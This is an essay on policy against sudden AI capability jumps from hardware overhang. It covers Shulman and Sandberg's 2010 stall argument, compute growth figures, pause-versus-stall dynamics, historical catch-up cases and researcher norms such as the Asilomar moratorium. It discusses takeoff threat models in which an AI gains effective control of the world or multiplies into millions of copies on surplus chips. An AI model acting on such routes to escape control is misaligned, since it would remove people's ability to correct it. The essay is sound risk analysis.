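# Policy tools against sudden AI capability jumps from hardware overhang

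## What is a hardware overhang, and why might a software stall end in a sudden jump?

Progress in artificial intelligence depends on the methods researchers use to build AI systems and the hardware that runs them, which can advance at different rates. People in the field use *compute* to mean both the chips and the computing power they supply for training and running AI. A *hardware overhang* occurs when more compute already exists than a newly found AI method needs. Whoever has the method can then scale it up at once, without waiting for more chips.

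According to *Hardware overhang*, a short AI forecasting reference page from AI Impacts, once one powerful AI system exists in an overhang, many probably do, because owners can switch their hardware to the new software. If the software arrives while the hardware for it is still very expensive, the first powerful system is expensive too, and such systems stay rare. *Computing Overhang*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, uses the term more loosely for any situation in which new algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. This definition leaves out whether there is enough hardware to scale up the new method. That matters for policy because a method ten times as efficient as its predecessor may still need more chips than anyone owns, and in that case nobody can scale it up quickly.

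Chess is one example of a hardware overhang. In 1997 the IBM supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, a post on the same forum, the modern chess program Stockfish plays at Deep Blue's level on a 486 personal computer from 1994. Ordinary desktop computers could therefore have played champion-level chess three years before the match if someone had written the program. The post estimates that better algorithms were equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in compute, or ten years of hardware progress. But existing chips add to an overhang only to the extent that they suit the new method. Chess programs built on neural networks run much less well on old machines, and a method that needs large memory or special processing units cannot use chips that lack them.

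A *software stall* is a long period in which AI methods improve little while hardware keeps improving or accumulating. The *breakthrough* is the new method that ends the stall. The longer the stall, the more hardware the breakthrough can run on, and the more abrupt the change may be.

### The argument of 2010

Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Anders Sandberg of Oxford presented this line of thought at a conference in Munich. Their paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010), begins with an older argument that they found in Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and Vernor Vinge. According to that argument, computer hardware keeps improving exponentially, so processing power beyond that of the human brain will be cheap within several decades. People will then probably develop the software for human-level AI within another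 two decades, so human-level AI will probably arrive before 2060.

The day after the talk, Sandberg (2010) gave a version in *Why early singularities are softer* with slightly later dates and one more step: cheap human-level processors by about 2040, human-level AI within thirty years of that, and an intelligence explosion by 2070. The "singularity" in both titles is another name for the intelligence explosion. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) describe it as AI programs becoming able to replace people in almost every field, including AI research, and then greatly speeding up technological progress as they design their successors.

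The argument depends mostly on its middle step, from cheap hardware to working software. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI performance tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines, and expected cheap machines with the power of a brain in the 2020s. On this view, hardware determines the timing, and the software is ready at roughly the same time. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter attributed the optimism of such forecasts to the same belief, that software "will not lag far behind".

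Sandberg thought the hardware step was plausible. He found the explosion step moderately plausible too, because people can copy a skilled AI and run it fast, and because evolution did not optimise humans for AI research. Critics such as Jaron Lanier, Douglas Hofstadter and David Chalmers had already attacked the middle step, arguing that people could have a very fast computer and still not know how to make it think.

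Much of the talk therefore dealt with how far hardware improvements had advanced AI. Shulman and Sandberg found a link, but it was weak in many domains. Faster machines had brought striking gains in chess, text processing and computer vision. They had also let researchers use larger datasets, and the growth of the computer industry had drawn more talented people into the field. But software improvements often produced bigger jumps. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved nearly as much.

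Their explanation was a serial bottleneck, meaning that some steps towards AI have to come one after another and adding people does not shorten them. Good new algorithms are rare, and researchers must design an experiment, build it and wait for the result before deciding what to try next. Sandberg suggested that 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 people working on the same problem for ten. If he was right, methods will improve slowly and unevenly, however fast chips improve. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) at Shulman's institute also suspected that AI was mainly a software problem and would require new insight.

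This picture of research is out of date in one respect, because finding new AI methods now takes large experiments that use a great deal of compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, works through an economic model in which researchers and compute are poor substitutes for each other. On one setting of the model, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold, because compute would run short. If compute matters that much to discovery, a growing stock of chips should itself help to end a stall, and very long stalls look less likely than they did in 2010.

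The last step of the argument depends on how much hardware exists when the first human-level AI runs. If software keeps pace with hardware, somebody will build the first such AI almost as soon as any machine can run it, and that machine will be close to the largest that researchers can afford. Sandberg's examples were future counterparts of the Sequoia supercomputer or Google's servers. Little computing power will remain for more copies, so further growth of AI will require new hardware and will at first roughly follow Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of transistors that a given sum buys.

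If software lags instead, hardware passes the level that a human-level AI would need and keeps improving for years or decades while researchers look for the missing ideas. When they find them, the AI can run on a machine far smaller than the largest available, and the remaining computing capacity is surplus. Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early transition that starts gradually, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. He thought it was "hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity".

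That last remark holds only if the stall ends in one large step. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of dangers from artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI at or above the human level across a wide variety of tasks), point out that a series of 1% upgrades would bring a more gradual transition than a single upgrade from chimpanzee level to roughly human level. Methods could improve slowly to the human level over many decades, with people applying each small gain on all the hardware they have. AGI would then arrive late and fairly smoothly. The 2010 argument does support the narrower claim that a large breakthrough after a long stall would cause an abrupt jump.

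The argument also distinguishes when advanced AI arrives from how fast it improves, which people still confuse. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that even aggressive forecasts such as *AI 2027* may be consistent with a gradual takeoff, where "takeoff" means the rise from human-level AI to something far beyond it. Shulman and Sandberg would go further and treat an early arrival as a reason to expect a gradual takeoff. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), a formal risk model, cites them for that view.

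The risk model, following Sotala and Yampolskiy, lists an overhang as one of several routes to an abrupt takeoff. An AI might also design ever faster hardware for itself or write ever better AI software. An overhang requires neither kind of self-improvement, because an AI could become a million workers within a short time by running as many copies on the spare hardware, without getting any smarter. But the routes can reinforce one another. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought describes AI systems that do AI research and improve software on existing chips. A large surplus of chips would give such systems more computing power from the start.

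### How spare hardware becomes capability

Sandberg assumed that an AI's effective intelligence is proportional to the amount of fast hardware its owner can give it. The simplest use of the hardware is to run more copies. Salamon and Bostrom (2011), who cite the Munich paper, observe in *The Intelligence Explosion* that creating the first AI requires research, but creating every later one requires only copying. Owners can keep buying hardware for new copies until another copy would earn less than its computation costs. They don't need to own all the chips beforehand, because cloud companies rent out computing power by the hour. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, finds that much of the world's AI compute is outside the top laboratories.

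Owners can also run the same AI faster, because software runs as fast as its hardware allows, while brains work at a fixed rate. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, imagine digital minds thousands or millions of times as fast as human ones. Adding more chips does little to speed up a calculation whose steps must run in sequence, so much of the extra speed has to come from better chips.

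The remaining use is to train a larger model, or to train a model for longer and on more data. In 2010 this was a vague possibility of "greater intellectual power", but it is now an ordinary way to improve AI. It depends on how much compute a developer can bring together for one training run, which has grown quickly. By Epoch AI's count, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A large training run takes weeks or months, whereas copying a model takes almost no time, so a jump might come in two waves, with many fast copies first and a stronger model some months later.

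Some arithmetic gives a sense of scale. Epoch AI (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is a figure for new chips. *Installed compute*, meaning all AI chips in working use at a given date, can grow at a different rate, but a separate estimate by Epoch AI (November 2026) has compute capacity growing 2.6-fold in a year, which is close. Suppose, then, that compute grows 2.5-fold a year and software stands still for five years:

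2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 2.5⁵ ≈ 98

If hardware grows 2.5-fold a year during a five-year stall, a method found at the end can use about 98 times as much hardware as it could have at the beginning. Had researchers found it at the beginning, they would have had about a year to see the effects of each 2.5-fold increase before the next, instead of getting the whole increase at once.

At the older pace of one doubling every two years, a 20-year stall contains ten doublings, which would multiply hardware by about 1,000. Moore's law, as Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* explains it, concerns the number of transistors on a chip for the same price, so a buyer with a fixed budget would get this thousandfold gain. Epoch AI's rate includes rising spending as well as better chips. If that rate held, a thousandfold increase would take about seven and a half years.

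Both sums assume that hardware keeps growing through the stall, which requires continued investment. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad notes that Moore's law held between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry put in astronomically more capital and labour. Investors may well stop buying chips if AI makes no progress for five years. Nobody can measure the surplus in advance either, because its size depends on how much computing power the unknown method will need. Sotala and Yampolskiy quote estimates of the brain's computing capacity ranging from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of November 2012 managed about 10¹⁶. Even if the two kinds of operation are roughly comparable, which is uncertain, that machine had between a tenth and a hundred times the capacity of a brain.

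Having 98 times the hardware does not mean having 98 times the capability. According to another *Summary* of the paper, Thorstad objects that better hardware has brought diminishing returns in intelligence over the last fifty years. This objection applies most to larger models and least to copies, since 98 times as many copies can get through nearly 98 times as many separate tasks. But they cannot finish one research project 98 times as fast, and Sandberg's own reasoning supports this point against him. If 10,000 researchers working for a year are no match for 1,000 working for ten years, a sudden influx of AI researchers will meet the same serial bottleneck. Faster thinking would shorten some of the steps, but not the time an experiment takes to run. The case for a sudden jump in the amount of work AI can do is therefore stronger than the case for an equally sudden jump in its intelligence.

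### A stall is different from a pause

In a software stall, researchers are trying to improve AI and failing. The stall isn't anyone's decision, and nobody knows when it will end. A *pause* is a halt to frontier AI development that governments or companies choose. Chips can accumulate during either, so people apply the idea of an overhang to both, but policymakers have different options in each case.

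During a pause, developers already know the current methods and can estimate roughly what those methods would gain from more compute. The people who imposed the pause can include chip production in it or lift it in stages. Its main weakness is that somebody may cheat. During a stall, nobody has the method that would end it, so nobody can cheat by using it, and no government can license it, test it or ban it by name. The breakthrough itself may be the first clear warning. Shulman and Sandberg's argument concerns stalls, so anyone who uses it against a pause has to show that these differences do not matter.

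### Why an abrupt change would be dangerous

Safety work mostly consists of finding and correcting faults, which takes time. Sotala and Yampolskiy define a hard takeoff as one in which an AI gains effective control of the world within a few years or less, leaving little chance to correct errors or tune the AI's goals gradually. An earlier definition set the limit at months, but they extended it because even a few years might be too short for society to react.

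A late breakthrough would also surprise most people because, in Sandberg's account, it would follow a long run of disappointing results, when few would have any reason to prepare. People could be surprised even after AI has arrived. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a takeoff that is gentle for ten years, which makes everyone complacent, and then turns abrupt when hardware suddenly improves.

A hardware overhang also rewards moving first. With the chips already in place, a developer with a lead of a few months could put a vast number of AIs to work before anyone else had one. But the lead is fragile, because a rival who learns the method can use the same chips to scale it up just as fast. Sandberg expected strong incentives to compromise on safety under these conditions. Muehlhauser and Bostrom add that a careful team which confines its AI gains little if less careful teams are close behind,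 and that governments may join the race. A gradual takeoff would give people longer to notice dangers, though it could also leave many AIs in competition and favour those least constrained by respect for human values.

Sandberg wrote that if software turned out to be the limit, it might be important to have protections in place before a late breakthrough: researchers who recognise the risk, incentives that limit the spread of the technology and arms races over it, and perhaps even a deliberate slowing of hardware progress. He thought this would be very hard, because most groups would not see the breakthrough coming and would have little reason to build and maintain extensive protections against something that seemed unlikely. He also doubted that anyone would want to slow Moore's law.

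## How likely is a stall followed by a jump?

As of December 2026, AI software is improving fast, so it is not in a stall. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in AI capabilities to better algorithms. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. That is about a tenth of the highest estimate Our World in Data gives for any notable model, which is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's largest models may have needed more than 10²⁶, as a reply in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out, because Anthropic's figure covers only most of the year's models. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His colleague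 Sam McCandlish thinks progress may speed up further as AI does more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

Estimates of the speed of software progress differ widely, but none of those cited here describes a stall. The speed is hard to measure because developers change their methods and the size of their training runs at the same time. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) placed models that had taken different tests on a single scale of capability, then separated the effect of bigger training runs from that of better methods. They found that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), collects rival estimates,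 which run from 1.5-fold a year for small models to 10-fold for the whole process of building a frontier model. It also gives a narrower measure, the compute needed to match OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 at predicting text, which fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

AI capabilities have also been improving faster. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and the best score on it rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came around when the first reasoning models appeared, which developers train by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the trend set by earlier reasoning models, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are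 improving rapidly* that models were quickly getting better at skills that matter for AI research.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous forum writer separates the index by company and finds that the rate of improvement roughly doubled once for each, in 2024 for OpenAI and in late 2025 for Anthropic. The writer suspects that both changes came from training reasoning models on a large scale. If so, they are a small test of the 2010 argument, since a new method arrived when developers already had many chips. Scores rose faster but did not leap to a new level within weeks. The test is weak because reasoning models extended existing language models and no stall had come before them.

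### How much hardware there is

Sales of AI computing power are growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chips after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Installed compute grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, compared with the rate of about 3.3-fold a year from 2022 that Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

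The capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in the same year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. It grew faster than raw computing power largely because newer chips are better at running the models behind these agents. At 4.6-fold a year, the world could run about 97 times as many agents (4.6³) after a three-year stall, almost the same increase as from five years of 2.5-fold growth. A breakthrough might not get the full benefit, though, because chip designers tune new chips for the models in use at the time.

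By about January 2026 installed compute had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. Together, 15 million of them could in principle do the arithmetic for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under an hour:

10²⁶ ÷ (15 million × 2 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3,300 seconds

At a third of that speed, which is closer to what large training runs achieve, it would take just under three hours. Nobody could link all these chips for a single run, and they are busy with other work. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla finds that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. But a hardware overhang does not require idle chips, since owners can switch busy ones to a method that earns more.

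### What a stall would look like now

Shulman and Sandberg wrote when faster computers had only a weak effect on AI in many fields. Developers today can get a better model by using more compute to train with an existing method. If all work on algorithms stopped, AI would therefore keep improving for some time as chips accumulated, though more slowly than now. Most of the new hardware would go into larger versions of existing models, and a later breakthrough would have to beat those models. A stall could end in a large jump only if existing methods stopped gaining much from extra compute.

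The other half of the argument is that hardware keeps accumulating. This has become easier to believe in one respect, because companies buy chips to run existing models for customers as well as for research. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (updated November 2026). Revenue from AI that is useful but no longer improving could pay for new chips for years.

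It probably could not pay for 2.5-fold growth every year. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks that a faster build-out would require dramatic economic changes. The size of the surplus depends heavily on this. If installed compute grew 2.6-fold last year, then last year's chips make up about 62% of the total (1.6 ÷ 2.6). Suppose that companies went on adding the same amount of computing power each year for five years and no chips wore out. Installed compute would then be about four times what it is today:

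1 + 5 × 0.62 ≈ 4.1

With 2.5-fold growth, it would be 98 times as large. A stall that only stopped chip sales from growing would therefore leave a much smaller surplus than the 2010 argument suggests.

### A plateau followed by a different kind of AI

Existing methods might stop improving with more compute if they have a ceiling that only a different kind of AI can pass. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued for this in *Foom & Doom*, a pair of forum posts from 2025. He expects large language models to level off below the most dangerous capabilities, and to be overtaken by another kind of AI whose learning algorithm is closer to that of the human brain. He also expects the new AI to need surprisingly little compute. He thinks very little research will separate a version that looks unimpressive from one far more capable than people, so most of the field will still be working on other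 approaches when it arrives.

This is the 2010 scenario with a reason for the stall, and it would also produce a very large overhang. Sotala and Yampolskiy quote estimates of the brain's computing capacity that range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Fifteen million H100s perform about 3 × 10²² operations per second, roughly the capacity of 300,000 to 300 million brains. This calculation ignores memory and assumes that the new AI would be about as efficient as a brain, which its first versions might not be.

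The brain is good evidence that a more efficient way of learning is possible, because people master new subjects from far less text than a language model reads. It is much weaker evidence about when researchers will find such a method, or whether language models will level off first. So far, progress in language models has sped up. If they keep improving at AI research, they may help find the new method, and the plateau could then be short or never happen.

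The last big change in model design is a useful precedent. In 2017 and 2018, researchers replaced an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, this made a huge difference, and the difference grows with the size of the training run. But until 2022, according to the same post, developers made their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on, which wasted some of their compute. The field took about four years to learn how to scale up transformers well. A new kind of AI might need a similar period of learning even if all the chips were ready on the first day, though researchers with AI assistants might get through it faster.

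Like the transformer, smaller inventions commonly give a larger advantage at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a network for each piece of text. The design might make a training run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. If researchers find it while runs are still small, the benefit arrives gradually as runs grow. If they find it once runs have reached 10²⁵ operations, they get the fourfold gain at once. This adds to the 2010 argument, because a late breakthrough could get more out of each chip as well as having more chips to run on.

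### Have other technologies jumped after a pause?

Chips could also accumulate because people hold back AI development. Kaplan's article replies to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on how well their models predict text. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A laboratory waiting at a limit could keep buying chips.

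People who worry about this usually imagine a longer and stricter pause, in which governments ban all progress in AI capabilities for five years while hardware keeps improving. When governments lift the ban completely, developers can suddenly train with far more compute than before, and *catch-up growth* follows, meaning unusually fast progress back towards the earlier trend. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger looked for other technologies that had followed a clear trend, paused, and then grown rapidly back to the trend. The search covered several hundred graphs from a database of 135 performance curves, most of which track a technology's cost and output over time, and 21 case studies of technical progress. Where a graph showed this pattern of pause and fast growth, Heninger checked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause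 and whether better inputs had caused the growth.

The closest match to a stall followed by a jump was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work. Nobody broke the record again until 1947, and it then changed little until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could get such engines only after the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car took the record for the first time, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years. They did not quite reach the old trend before another pause. Heninger notes that the record has little economic or strategic value, and that with more money at stake somebody might have built a jet car sooner. AI developers have a great deal of money at stake, so they would probably use new hardware as soon as they were allowed to.

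Heninger also looked at technologies that a government had banned and later fully legalised. The United States prohibited alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industrial methods improved at home and legal production continued abroad. Heninger could not find good data on costs, but people drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price. The cost of building nuclear reactors in the United States fell during the 1960s, then rose sharply as safety rules tightened. Advocates of nuclear power hope that lighter rules would bring back the costs of the 1960s, but they do not expect costs to fall immediately to where the old trend would have taken them by now.

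Heninger answers "No" to the question in the title, but only for pauses with an outside cause. The survey deliberately leaves out technologies that stalled because further progress was technically hard. Heninger grants that AI might stall in this way and then advance quickly under a new approach, which is the problem Shulman and Sandberg described, but treats it as separate from the effects of a ban.

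The graph that looked most like an overhang showed a technical stall instead. The capacity of optical cables grew steadily through several generations of design, paused, and then rose quickly back to its trend. Most new generations had required one major change, but the fourth required three that worked only in combination, so it came late and brought a larger improvement. Particle accelerators also advanced in waves, with slow growth as each design approached its limits and fast growth when physicists found a new one.

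These two cases show that a technology can stall for technical reasons and then catch up. They do not show that a stock of unused hardware made the catch-up faster, because the new cable design was the larger improvement. We also can't estimate from them how often stalls end in jumps, since Heninger did not set out to count them. In the survey, growth before a sudden leap had more often been accelerating than paused, which is evidence against the 2010 pattern.

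### Return to trend, or resume at the old rate?

Stein-Perlman, in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, describes two simple models of what happens after a pause. In the first, progress has an underlying curve, and developers catch up with it when the pause ends. In the second, they start again from where they stopped and improve at the old rate. If a pause lasted from 2027 to 2032, the first model implies that developers would soon jump to the level they would have had in 2032 without any pause. The second implies that they would begin 2032 with the capabilities of 2027 and reach that level only in 2037, a five-year delay. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere in between but does not know where.

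One way to separate the models is to imagine that someone in 2018 had performed a training run as large as the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. If the result had been nearly as good as GPT-4, that would mean compute mattered most, and a developer who suddenly gets more of it can catch up. A much worse result would mean that developers needed the years in between to learn how to use the compute. Stein-Perlman leans towards thinking that experience matters, and suggests that a run of 10²⁸ operations would go better for a team that had done one of 10²⁷ the year before.

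Existing AI also helps to produce the next generation in several other ways. It speeds up research, earns revenue that pays for larger runs, generates data and attracts talented staff. A pause weakens all of these, so Stein-Perlman considers a full return to trend even less realistic. Heninger adds that demand from AI developers helps to drive progress in chips. Fast cars, by contrast, were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so engines went on improving while the speed record stood still. A pause in AI would remove some of the demand for better chips, and investors and students might turn to other fields. (Heninger also doubts that governments would lift a ban completely.)

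A stall would have many of the same effects as a pause, because investors are no more patient with a technical failure than with a ban. Learning would be harder after a stall, because nobody would have trained a large system with the new method yet. But a stall might not reduce revenue much if customers kept paying for existing AI.

All this concerns training better models. Developers need to learn much less to run more copies of a model. In a comment under Stein-Perlman's post, a reader guesses that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and that a single copy can run on about eight, so the training chips could run 1,250 copies. The reader adds that a model three times as large takes about nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run, so the chips used to train a larger model can run more copies of it. Even if capabilities only resumed improving at the old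 rate after a pause, developers could start out running far more copies of the first new model than they did of its predecessor.

### Compute as a source of new methods

If new methods come from large experiments, more chips should shorten a stall, and developers do devote a lot of compute to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other trial training.

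Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn this idea into a simple model. Let A stand for the efficiency of algorithms and E for the compute that developers spend on experiments. The speed at which A improves is proportional to

A^(1−β) × E^λ

The number λ says how much extra experiments help, and β says how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate for long enough, algorithms settle into steady growth too:

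growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

Developers must therefore keep increasing their compute to keep software progress steady as new ideas get harder to find. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of software. The growth rate of AI systems' "time horizon" then halves too. This is the length of software task, measured in hours of human work, that the systems complete half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and would instead double about every fourteen months if compute grew half as fast.

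Whitfill and colleagues tested one prediction of their model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. Time horizons rose with training compute almost as predicted, although the gains levelled off a little at the highest levels of compute, and the researchers do not treat the result as decisive. Under OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028, their model predicts that AI will reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029.

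According to this model, software is unlikely to stall while research compute keeps growing fast. If compute slows first, software slows with it, and the surplus builds up more slowly too. But the model assumes that more experiments always produce more progress, so it cannot rule out a stall. If progress depends on an idea that experiments on current systems do not suggest, as in Byrnes's scenario, researchers could use a hundred times as much compute and still not find it.

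Past gains in efficiency may have depended on growing compute in another way. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a paper that attributes much of the apparent progress in algorithms to a few older ones, such as the transformer, whose advantage kept widening as training runs grew. Without larger runs, the measured improvement would have been much smaller. This makes a software stall more likely if compute stops growing. It also means that part of today's rapid progress may come from ideas that are several years old, so researchers may be finding important new ones more slowly than the sixfold figure suggests.

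AI that does research could change these relationships, because a developer can add researchers by running more copies. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would accelerate without any growth in compute or human staff if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been around 9% since coding agents arrived, and think it has been rising. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds such a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations based on recent trends. That figure is probably too high, because Tadepalli's model leaves out the possibility that research runs short of compute for experiments. If the acceleration occurs, AI could improve very suddenly on chips already installed, with no stall beforehand.

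### Which version is most plausible?

The original version, in which hardware improves for decades while software stands still, now has little support. Software is improving quickly, more compute helps researchers find new methods, and investors would be unlikely to keep increasing spending for that long without results. A plateau of a few years is much more plausible, because businesses could keep buying chips to run the AI they already had. Installed compute would grow about sevenfold in two years at last year's rate, or slightly more than double if chip sales stayed flat.

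Either increase is small compared with the uncertainty about how much compute a new method would need. Estimates for the brain alone differ by a factor of a thousand. With 15 million H100-equivalents in place by early 2026, a method that needed little enough compute could spread very widely even without a prior stall. One that needed far more might have to wait for more chips even after a ten-year stall. The length of the stall therefore matters less than it did in the 2010 argument.

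A deliberate pause is more likely than a technical plateau in the next few years, since the leading laboratories are already discussing limits and there is no sign of a plateau. Evidence on pauses suggests that developers would partly catch up afterward. They would quickly run many extra copies of their models, but capability would rise more slowly as they relearned how to train at a larger scale. A plateau that ended with a new kind of AI is less likely but could lead to a more abrupt jump, because the new method might need far less compute and few people would be watching for it.

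## What can norms among researchers achieve?

Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* lists researchers who recognise the risk as the first protection. A software stall ends when somebody has the missing idea. Before any official knows about it, that person and a few colleagues decide whether to test the idea, on how many chips, and, if it works, whether to scale it up, publish it, share the code or warn somebody. A norm is a shared expectation about what people in that position should do, for example that nobody runs a large test until someone outside the team has examined the small one.

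Publication matters more than usual in a hardware overhang, because rivals already have the chips to start scaling up a published method within days. Researchers can delay this by keeping the method to themselves, but the surplus of chips remains, and another team could still have the same idea.

The history of reasoning models suggests that norms against publishing a new method may not delay its spread by much. OpenAI released o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining its training method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and published its method. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to guard the secret, and its lead lasted about four months. An idea that researchers had missed for years might be harder to rediscover, but rivals would search much more intensively once they knew somebody had succeeded.

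### What a norm needs in order to hold

A norm is easiest to keep in a small community whose members agree that the danger is real, notice when somebody breaks the rule, and can punish that person. A breakthrough after years of disappointment would make all of these conditions harder to maintain.

A long stall would at least shrink the field, and the researchers who stayed might know one another well. But in a scenario like Byrnes's, the inventors may work outside the mainstream and not belong to any group that has discussed the danger.

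Belief in the danger would probably weaken the most. After ten years of AI falling short of its promises, a researcher who warns about runaway AI will sound out of touch. Even the inventors of a major advance may mistake it for another small gain, in which case they would not report it.

Breaches of a norm would be hard to detect at first. Anyone can test a new learning algorithm on an ordinary computer, and a small training run looks like any other job in a data centre. Scaling up takes many chips and more people know about it, so a norm about large runs is easier to enforce than one about small tests or private conversations.

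The penalties for breaking norms are also weaker in industry than in universities, where a scientist can lose grants and reputation. A company may win a market by breaking them, and employees who object may suffer instead.

### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

Biologists have tried this kind of restraint. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how another biologist, Robert Pollack, heard of the plan at a summer course and urged Berg to stop it. Mertz dropped the project, but this delayed the technique by two years at most. Two years later John Morrow, a student in the same laboratory, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to clone animal genes in bacteria, the kind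 of experiment Mertz had given up.

The new experiments alarmed scientists at a conference that summer, and they asked the US National Academy of Sciences to act. Berg gathered a small group in April 1974. Their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), appeared in *Science* in July with eleven signatures, including those of Cohen, Boyer and James Watson. Recombinant DNA joins genetic material from different sources, and the signatories asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with it:

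- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have in nature;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

The letter was narrower than the ban on all recombinant DNA experiments that AI Impacts describes. For other work with animal DNA, the signatories asked only for careful thought. They also called for an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments.

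Many scientists protested, but everyone kept to the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met for four days at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. The scientists decided, though not unanimously, to let most of the work resume under strict conditions.

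Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, proposed matching containment to the estimated risk. The mildest experiments required little more than lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench, while the riskiest required air locks, showers and filtered exhaust air. For many experiments, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The participants agreed to keep deferring some work, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes and growing more than ten litres of culture that might make harmful products.

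The NIH issued detailed guidelines in July 1976. None of the bills in Congress became law, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withdraw its money from anyone who ignored the rules. Within a few years experience had shown that the dangers were minimal, and the authorities relaxed some restrictions.

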